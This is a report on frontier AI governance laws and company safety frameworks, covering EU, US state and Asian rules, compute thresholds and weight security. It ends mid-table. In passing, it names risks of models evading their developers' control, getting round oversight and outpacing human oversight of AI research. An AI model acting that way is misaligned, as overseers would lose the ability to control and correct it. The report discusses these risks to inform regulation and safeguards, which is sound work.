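# Governance frameworks for frontier AI: what they require and how they relate to technical safety measures

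## Policy rules, work procedures and technical safeguards

Governance frameworks for frontier AI are the laws, official codes and company commitments under which developers assess, limit and report the dangers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The main laws are the European Union's AI Act and three state laws, in California, New York and Illinois. Other frameworks include an EU code of practice, several international pledges and the safety frameworks that companies write for themselves. All of them address severe harms, such as help with building biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control.

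All of these instruments bind organisations, but a technical safeguard or a decision by someone on duty is usually what stops a thief from copying a model or a user from extracting instructions for a weapon. A rule reduces risk only if it affects those safeguards or decisions.

### How developers build, test and release a model

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a general-purpose model into stages. In training, an algorithm runs the model through billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the strength of its internal connections when it makes mistakes. The weights are the numbers that record those strengths, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset to improve the model in one field or change how it responds. Deployment means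 making the model available to the public, business customers or the developer's own staff.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, and in this field the focus is mostly on dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company runs these tests before deployment and compares the results with performance levels fixed in advance. A low score can help rule out that a model has crossed a danger threshold. If the score is high, the company looks for further evidence, such as probing by human experts, because the score alone does not prove that the model has crossed the threshold. The company also treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because better tools may later draw more out of the same model.

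Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from the system built around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. A filter that blocks harmful requests is often part of the system, in which case someone who steals the model's weights gets the model without the filter.

### Three kinds of control

A policy-level control is a duty or limit that a law, an official code or a public commitment places on an organisation. A procedure acts on decisions by requiring people or systems to complete a step first, such as a sign-off before release. A technical safeguard, such as safety training, input filters, access controls or monitoring, acts on the model or the system around it.

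Procedures and safeguards can be hard to separate. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, protects its models with two-party controls. The requirement that two people agree is a procedure, and the software that blocks access until both have identified themselves is a safeguard. The software enforces the requirement, which would otherwise depend on everyone's good behaviour.

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, makes a similar separation for an AI agent that buys supplies for a company. The rule that a human must approve any purchase above 5,000 euros translates well into software, since the amount is known before the order goes out. The rule that suppliers should be ranked fairly does not, and Koch leaves it to design choices, audits and human review. Koch also warns that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its agent lacks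 meaningful controls when it acts. The paper argues this from the nature of the standards and measures no actual companies, so it shows that the gap can exist but not how common it is.

The central question is therefore when a policy-level control causes, replaces or merely describes a technical safeguard. A rule causes a safeguard if the developer would otherwise have built something weaker or nothing at all. It describes one if the safeguard already existed and the rule only records it. Replacing a safeguard is respectable when a company holds back a model it cannot make safe, but bad when the company writes a document about safety instead of building the safeguard.

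### One duty from statute to safeguard

Governance requirements usually pass through five levels. A statute sets a general duty, and an official code or technical standard specifies what meeting it involves. The developer's safety framework turns both into the company's own commitments. Procedures then assign the resulting decisions to people, and technical safeguards implement the commitments within the AI system. Evidence moves in the opposite direction, with logs and test results going to internal reviewers and outside auditors, whose findings go into published reports and the regulator's file.

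California's rule on unreleased model weights is a good test case because it protects something definite. The rule is part of the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It applies to large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Each company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing its approach to ten matters, the seventh of which is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The act gives no further detail on how to secure the weights, such as whether to encrypt them, who may have access, or what kind of attacker the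 defences should withstand.

For the second link, the developer must describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice, but it can choose which standards. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance with the AI Act, goes further. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), from the Dutch organisation ALLAI, summarises the Code as having developers choose security measures to fit a stated "Security Goal". Suitable measures include preventing unauthorised network access and guarding against insiders. An example framework from METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates models, turns the Code's requirements into specific measures such as encrypting the weights.

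OpenAI uses a single document as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. In that document, it aligns its security programme with ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and with three related standards. The document also describes work procedures and technical safeguards. The procedures include approval by several people for access to weights, regular review of who holds access, and screening and training of staff. The safeguards include encryption of the weights in storage and in transit, limits on the rate of access, and isolated environments for running models, with outgoing connections restricted by default.

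OpenAI lists detailed access logs, simulated attacks, vulnerability scans, ISO 27001 certification and outside audits of its security controls, but SB 53 requires much less of this evidence to reach the state. The company must publish a description of its security measures. It may redact whatever would endanger its cybersecurity if it explains the redaction and keeps the full text for five years. Under the act, it must report a theft of model weights as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft results in death or bodily injury.

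California requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and its Attorney General can seek up to one million dollars per violation from a developer that fails to do so or makes a materially false statement about its compliance. The strength of the duty therefore depends on how the company words its framework. OpenAI states that it encrypts its weights, which an auditor could check, but it says only that the granting of access to unreleased models "may be monitored and logged", which is very hard to breach. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of twelve developers, concludes that such discretionary language limits what a regulator can verify, and that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a means of outside accountability. Seven of the twelve scored zero on the involvement of internal audit.

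### Rules about processes, disclosures, safeguards and outcomes

Legislators could have written the California rule differently. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) distinguishes prescriptive regulation, which specifies particular conduct or technology; performance-based regulation, which specifies a result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it; and management-based regulation, which requires a firm to evaluate its own risks and plan how to handle them. Disclosure rules are a fourth type. A rule on securing model weights could take any of these forms.

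| A rule can require | Applied to unreleased weights | What an inspector would check |
|---|---|---|
| A process | Identify likely thieves, plan defences, review the plan every year | Whether the plan exists and staff follow it |
| A disclosure | Publish a description of the defences | Whether the description appeared and is true |
| A particular safeguard | Keep the weights encrypted at all times | Whether the encryption is in place |
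| An outcome | Let no unauthorised person obtain the weights | Whether anyone did |

SB 53 combines process requirements with disclosure requirements. Because a company must also comply with its own commitments, any specific safeguard it promises becomes a prescriptive rule for that company alone. Its competitors may face stricter or laxer rules.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue for process rules because AI tools differ too much and change too quickly for a regulator to fix the right design in advance, and because developers know more about their products than any regulator does. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025) adds that outcome rules are hard to monitor and enforce when one model performs many functions. The required outcome is also hard to define. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) offers as a possible principle that "frontier AI systems should be safe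 and secure", which is so broad that most developers could claim to follow it.

Process rules have been used in other fields. Coglianese and Crum cite lower toxic air pollution in American states that made firms plan for pollution prevention, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food producers had to analyse their own hazards, though they add that good results are never guaranteed. These examples are only partly encouraging for frontier AI. Inspectors can check whether pollution and food safety plans work by measuring emissions and counting cases of food poisoning. Catastrophes from frontier models are hopefully too rare to count, so a regulator can judge a plan only by its contents.

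Weight security also varies less than the problems process rules are meant to handle, because weights are files and guarding them is much the same task whatever the model is for. Koch reserves automatic enforcement for cases where the event is observable beforehand, the rule is clear and the harm is hard to undo. A large file leaving a data centre seems to fit. Coglianese and Crum accept targeted prescriptions where best practice is well established, such as requiring a chatbot to give out a crisis hotline when someone asks about self-harm, so a short list of compulsory protections for weights would be consistent with their argument. However, attackers adapt, and a list in a statute would become outdated faster than legislators could amend it.

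### From voluntary pledges to law

Companies wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards for more capable models. That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, four major developers agreed to open their models to government testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet provided access, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly.

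The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more detailed. Sixteen organisations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, to explain how they would stay below them, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France (text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). In the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model at all. They also promised "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". The text sets no penalty for breaking these commitments, but weight security still became a standard heading in company policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it among the components that recur across the policies of twelve companies.

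Binding law followed within about a year. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission starting a year later (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, and convened an expert working group (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The group's principle in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) was "trust but verify". SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, that under this approach companies design the practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the claims. They credit SB 53 with inspiring the New York and Illinois frameworks.

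The order of events suggests that SB 53 described weight security practices the leading companies had already adopted. OpenAI (2025) reported in February of that year that it had already invested heavily in protecting unreleased weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) records that in May, four months before Newsom signed the act, the company began applying a stricter standard against theft under its own policy. The legislature acknowledged in the act's findings that publishing frameworks was already an industry practice, though some developers followed it inconsistently. The law may have had more effect on those developers than on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose documents are the easiest to quote.

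Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, argues that the law makes developers' commitments more permanent because they can no longer abandon them "quietly" when competition increases. This claim depends mostly on the word "quietly", since the act allows a developer to rewrite its framework, and even weaken it, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Until the developer does so, its old commitments remain binding.

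## Finding out which frameworks apply

Whether a developer has these duties depends on how much computation it used to train its model, how much it earns, where it offers the model, and the date. As of December 2026, New York's law and the first part of Illinois's are not yet in effect, but both take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Framework | Legal force | Whom it covers | Responsible authority | Start |
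|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Binding | Providers that place such a model on the EU market; heavier duties for models with systemic risk, which the act presumes above 10^25 training operations | European Commission, through its AI Office | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary | Providers that sign it | AI Office | July 2025 |
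| California SB 53 | Binding | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Binding | Same tests, for models with some connection to New York | An office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding | Same tests | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
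| China, Interim Measures for generative AI services | Binding | Services open to the public in mainland China; no computation test | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other ministries | 15 August 2023 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Binding | AI businesses active in the Korean market; safety duties from 10^26 operations | Ministry of Science and ICT | 22 January 2026 |
| United Kingdom, testing by the AI Security Institute | Voluntary | Developers that agree to testing | AI Security Institute | November 2023 |

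### Three state laws with the same definitions

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. All three define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, since developers release their models nationwide.

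Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which did not follow this template, on 19 December 2025 (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and she had already agreed changes with the legislature. On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced the original article with a text close to California's, so summaries of the act from 2025 are out of date.

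The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. This probably excludes very few models, because a model on the internet arguably operates in New York as soon as someone there uses it. The act exempts accredited New York colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI models.

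New York also requires large developers to register. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement naming its owners and contacts and paid its share of the cost of oversight. The new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that file, so outsiders can see which developers consider themselves covered. Illinois will publish a similar list, but SB 53 creates no register.

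Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026 (DLA Piper, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). Under the enrolled text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, registration, incident reporting and whistleblower protection start on 1 January 2027. The audits and the duty to write and publish a safety framework start on 1 January 2028, though DLA Piper mentions the later date only for the audits. The later start for frameworks should matter little to companies that already publish one under California's law.

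### The EU's two levels of duty

The AI Act mainly regulates uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk, from banned practices such as social scoring down to uses with little or no risk. The act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter because a single model can serve uses at every level. The act is still changing. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus added a ban, effective from December 2026, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images.

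Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Its provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties, including risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

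The act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations. A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model crosses this threshold, or once it knows that the model will. It can then argue that the model lacks the capabilities that would justify the heavier duties. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as the number of users, benchmark results and the kinds of input the model accepts. Providers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

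Signing the Code is optional even for providers of systemic-risk models. Most of the leading American developers signed in 2025, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A provider that does not sign still has the same duties under the act and must show in some other way that it complies.

A developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on the model, unless the model has systemic risk. The developer must still adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. The guidelines define "free and open-source" strictly, so a licence that forbids commercial use does not qualify.

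The American state laws contain no exception for open models. SB 53 defines deployment to include making a model available to others for "modification, copying, or combination with other software" (AGORA). A developer that releases the weights of a frontier model must therefore publish the same transparency report as one that launches a chatbot.

Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Very few companies fine-tune on that scale. If the company cannot find out how much computation the original took, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

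California's definition seems to exclude most modifiers too. It defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, which suggests that only the company's own computation counts. New York copied this wording. Illinois's shorter definition covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", which leaves more room to argue that the original developer's computation also counts.

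### China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

China regulates AI services according to their audience. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services apply to companies that offer text, images, audio or video from generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must complete a security assessment and file details of the algorithm with the authorities. These checks focus mostly on content and apply regardless of how much computation was used in training. The measures exempt research and products not open to the mainland public. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, issued in September 2025, discusses weapons and loss of human control but is not binding.

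South Korea's AI Basic Act is closer to the American laws. It requires companies whose systems pass a computation threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, and to set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The government's enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and adds conditions about how advanced and how risky the system is. The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines, so it has mostly offered guidance in the law's first year.

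The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier models in force. Its AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models under agreements with their developers, but it cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. The institute's technical work is influential, but UK law gives developers almost no duties specific to frontier AI.

### Counting training operations

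Training a conventional language model takes about six operations for each parameter and each token. A parameter is one of the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word in the training data. Two of the six operations go into computing the model's prediction, and the other four into working out how to adjust the parameters. This gives a simple estimate:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

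For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, the result is:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

The model's training compute is well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and well below the three states' threshold of 10^26. Its developer must notify the Commission, but is not a frontier developer under California law unless it plans to train the model further.

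Suppose the developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. If this stage takes another 7 × 10^25 operations, the total is 1.06 × 10^26, just above the American threshold. SB 53 counts the computation used for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Without this rule, a developer could stay below the threshold by moving computation from the original training run to later stages, as many developers have already been doing for technical reasons.

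The total depends on what the developer counts. During reinforcement learning, generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes another six. If the 7 × 10^25 operations include both, a quarter of them went into generating attempts. Leaving those out reduces the stage to 5.25 × 10^25 and the total to 8.85 × 10^25, back below California's threshold. SB 53 refers to "computing for" reinforcement learning, which seems to include generating the attempts, but the act does not settle the point. A recital of the EU act, which helps to interpret its rules, expressly includes computation used to generate synthetic training data.

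For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should include only the active parameters. If our 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion per token, the original training run would take 3.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the EU's threshold.

### The revenue test

Under SB 53, anyone who starts training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report when it deploys a model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, and the $500 million revenue threshold for that group includes affiliates' revenue. These companies must also follow a safety framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and send the state a summary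 of any assessment of risks from internal use.

An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. The whole group's revenue therefore counts for a laboratory inside a large technology company, but a minority investor's revenue does not count for an independent start-up. A company whose revenue grows quickly stays in the category with lighter requirements until the following January.

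The examples below assume that each company offers its model in the EU and in California.

| Company | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained a model with 3.6 × 10^25 operations; revenue of $2 billion | Systemic-risk duties | None |
| Trained a model with 1.06 × 10^26 operations; revenue of $200 million | Systemic-risk duties | Lighter duties |
| Trained a model with 1.06 × 10^26 operations; revenue of $2 billion | Systemic-risk duties | All duties |
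| Fine-tuned another company's model of 1.06 × 10^26 operations, using 10^24 of its own; revenue of $2 billion | No duties as a model provider | Probably none |

The revenue test spares small companies the cost of compliance, but revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, and not a very good one to who can afford to train it. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many developers have used for training, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Reaching 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, which cost about $140 million at $2 an hour, and newer chips make this cheaper. A well-funded laboratory with no product could therefore train a frontier model without California requiring it to have a safety framework.

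### Training computation as a stand-in for danger

Legislators use the number of operations as a proxy for risk. The threshold is meant to pick out the models most likely to have dangerous capabilities, and the obvious test is to look for highly capable models that fall below it.

One example is V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it built by giving V3 some further reinforcement learning. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, then among the strongest models available, on several mathematics and programming benchmarks. These results show that a developer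 can get close to the frontier while staying far below both thresholds, although the benchmarks do not measure whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

There are several reasons to expect more such cases. Better training methods reduce the computation needed to reach the same capability. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, so that the small model acquires abilities developed with someone else's computation. Models can also solve harder problems by working on them for longer after release, and training thresholds don't include that computation. Meanwhile, as computing prices fall, more ordinary models exceed any fixed threshold. A threshold that never changes will eventually cover models that nobody worries about and miss some that it should cover.

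I would still be reluctant to drop it, if the alternative is a legal test based on capabilities.

Developers know roughly how much computation a training run will take before they start it, but they can measure capabilities only once there is a model to test. The amount of computation is also harder to manipulate than a test score, which a developer can keep low by testing carelessly. Most importantly, the threshold only has to identify which developers must find out whether their models are dangerous. Those developers' own tests then determine which safeguards they need.

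Missing a dangerous model is worse than covering a harmless one, because a dangerous model below the threshold may get no required tests, while a harmless model above it only means some testing and paperwork for its developer. This favours a fairly low threshold, or a power to add individual models, which the Commission has and the American states lack.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and input from academics, industry, open-source developers and government. It must also consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Computation thresholds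 meet these last three criteria better than capability tests do, although outsiders can verify a developer's total only if they know a good deal about its chips and training runs.

The department can only recommend changes for the legislature to make. Its review also aims only to keep the definitions focused on developers at the frontier. A cheap model that is a year behind the frontier could be dangerous and still fall outside an up-to-date definition. The legislature acknowledged this when it passed SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may later pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". New York's DIGIT must recommend any updates to that state's law in annual reports from 2028, and the Illinois agency must do the same for its law from 2029.

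### Foreign models with downloadable weights

All three state laws place their duties on the developer that trained the model. This works best when the developer also runs the model for its customers, and much less well when the developer is abroad and anyone can download the weights.

DeepSeek publishes the weights of V3 and R1, so American companies can run these models on their own computers and build products on them. Under California's SB 53, using a Chinese model does not make a company a frontier developer, and fine-tuning one rarely would. The law has no territorial limit, so it might cover the Chinese developer, but only if training the model took more than 10^26 operations. Even then, California would struggle to enforce a penalty against a company with no staff or assets in the United States. The developer also cannot monitor or withdraw copies that run on other people's computers,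 so it may never learn of an incident that it would have to report. China's own measures do not cover these American uses, because they apply to services for the public in mainland China.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from its model's distribution, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU counts as the model's provider. Responsibility then falls to a company within the regulator's reach, though that company may know very little about how the model was trained.

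A government could also regulate the users, whom it can reach, for example by barring foreign models from public contract work. Such a ban would do more to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers than to prevent catastrophic misuse, since procurement rules are unlikely to deter a criminal from misusing a downloaded model.

### The federal position

The United States has no federal statute that sets comparable duties, and the federal government has spent much of the past year trying to limit the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. The order called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and announced an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws inconsistent with that policy (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

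An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or with a federal statute, and until it succeeds, developers must comply. New York has continued its preparations despite the order.

A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation. This is a reasonable worry about AI regulation in general but a weak objection to these laws, which share their definitions and most of their duties. Davis Wright Tremaine identifies differences in the responsible agencies, audits and whistleblower rules, but a company can deal with most of them by following the strictest version.

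Congress could override the states directly. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, the draft would preempt, or displace, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people use and deploy models.

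The draft would replace the state frontier laws with similar federal standards. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks covering catastrophic risk, weight security, incidents and internal use. The definition of catastrophic risk uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. A document from Trahan's office describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as "federalized", with state attorneys general keeping the power to enforce the new federal standards. Roll Call points out that the draft does not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it.

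The line between development and deployment would also be hard to draw. A duty to secure unreleased weights clearly concerns development. SB 53's transparency report is harder to classify, because it is due when a developer deploys a model but much of it covers testing done beforehand. A developer could therefore dispute a state's claim that the reporting duty survives.

The main disagreement is over what states could do next. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft turns the current floor for state legislation "into a federal ceiling". Developers might notice little change in the duties that states have already enacted. The greater effect would be that states could no longer go further, as Illinois did when it added audits to the Californian template. Supporters can answer that one federal regulator would have more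 expertise than three state offices, and that the preemption would expire after three years. The strength of that answer depends on whether Congress would keep the federal rules up to date, and its record on technology gives little reason to expect that it would.

A narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), followed in July. It takes its provisions from the Great American AI Act and would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Just before the draft appeared, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

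The state laws provide for a federal standard that does not preempt them. California and New York can each designate federal rules on incident reporting that are at least roughly as strict as their own, and a developer that follows those rules satisfies the state's reporting duty. Illinois lets developers satisfy its whole act by following a designated federal standard, but only if that standard also requires comparable independent audits. With no such federal statute in place, developers have to plan for the state rules. Any bill the current Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027, two days after New York's law takes effect.

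## Writing the safety framework the rules require

The EU Code, like SB 53, calls for a safety framework. Companies that sign the Code promise to adopt one, carry it out and keep it current. Both texts leave the developer to answer the hardest questions, such as which abilities make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection, and how much protection is enough.

The table pairs each of the ten subjects in AGORA's text of SB 53 with the closest requirement in the Future of Life Institute's summary of the Code.

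| Subject under SB 53 | Nearest requirement of the Code |
|---|---|
| 1. Use of national and international standards and industry best practice | A "state-of-the-art" framework |
| 2. Thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities | Measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the developer's models have not reached |
| 3. Safeguards that follow from the assessments | An outline of the safeguards for each tier |
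| 4. Review of assessments and safeguards before release or extensive internal use | Development, release and use only if the risk is acceptable |
| 5. Use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards | An account of how outside input, including from governments, affects decisions; access for independent evaluators after release |
| 6. Revision of the framework | A review at least once a year, and sooner after a serious incident or a marked change in risk |
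| 7. Security of unreleased weights | Security measures, under a separate commitment |
| 8. Response to critical safety incidents | Tracking and reporting of serious incidents, under a separate commitment |
| 9. Internal governance to make sure staff carry out the framework | Clear responsibilities for managing systemic risk |
| 10. Risks from internal use, including models that get round oversight | The rule on acceptable risk, which also applies to development and use |

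California and the Code differ most on the fourth subject. California requires a developer to describe how it reviews its assessments before a release, but sets no level of risk at which the developer must not release the model. Commitment 4 of the Code requires a signatory to choose and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk, and to go ahead only if the model meets them.

The framework must also leave a safety margin in case a model gains abilities after the assessment, the tests miss some of what it can do, or users find ways around the safeguards. OpenAI, for example, has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it, even without direct evidence.

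Unlike SB 53, Commitment 1 requires signatories to forecast when their models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far, and to explain the assumptions behind the forecast. This is useful because some safeguards, especially better security, take a long time to build and must be ready before the model is. The yearly review is also stricter than SB 53's, because signatories must check both whether the framework is still adequate and whether their staff have followed it.

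The two systems also differ in who can read the framework. California requires developers to publish it, so anyone can read all but the redacted passages. Under the Code, the AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days of the framework's confirmation, while the public gets a summary at most.

### A threshold as a conditional rule

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample framework based on both sets of requirements and written from the perspective of an imaginary developer. A key in the November version marks which passages come from the Code, which from SB 53 and which from neither. The example names a risk, defines a level of capability at which it becomes serious, attaches safeguards to that level, and provides for a decision on whether to go ahead.

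The Code names four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, which means using a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful people. California's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention manipulation.

Written out in full, METR's rule on cyberattacks runs roughly as follows. The words in bold leave room for judgement.

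> If a model, tested with **state-of-the-art** methods for drawing out its abilities, can solve with 50% reliability offensive cyber challenges that take a **median human expert** eight hours, then before developing such a model the developer must have security that keeps **most** malicious attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the developer must verify the identity of customers who want its **advanced** cyber capabilities, monitor for criminal use, ban offenders and **potentially** inform the police. The developer must also make a **best effort** to train the model to refuse harmful requests and to filter its inputs and outputs. It may go ahead only if it **deems** the remaining risk **acceptable**, with an **appropriate** safety margin.

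The developer has to choose the challenges and estimate how long experts need for them, so the condition is less exact than its numbers make it look. The choice of tests can determine whether the rule applies, because a model that does well on puzzles from hacking competitions may do much worse against a real company's network.

The words "before developing" create a timing problem, since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. METR proposes running lighter tests during training, including one each time effective compute doubles. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for improvements in training methods. If these tests show a model approaching the threshold, the developer has some time to improve its security.

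"Acceptable" is the most important word in the rule because the model's release depends on it. The numbers determine only which safeguards apply. What counts as acceptable depends on who decides. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

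Some risks are harder to handle this way. For chemical and biological weapons, METR defines the threshold partly by whether a model performs about as well on relevant benchmarks as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers had decided, as a precaution, to treat them as possibly dangerous. The tier covers weapons that could kill more than 100 people, a higher bar than SB 53 sets. For harmful manipulation, the Code requires a measurable tier, but METR's August version only notes that the developer should define one. OpenAI's public summary of its own framework doesn't provide one either. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests before it.

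METR warns that its example may not fully comply with the rules, and does not consider it state-of-the-art or sufficient to reduce risks to an acceptable level. A developer could copy the example, fill in the gaps and have a document that looks complete to a regulator, but still have little reason to think its models are safe.

### Three thresholds for the same risk

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) use the same basic structure as METR's document, but the thresholds can differ widely. All three documents address the danger that models will automate AI research and make progress too fast for anyone to oversee.

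| Document | The model crosses the threshold if | What follows |
|---|---|---|
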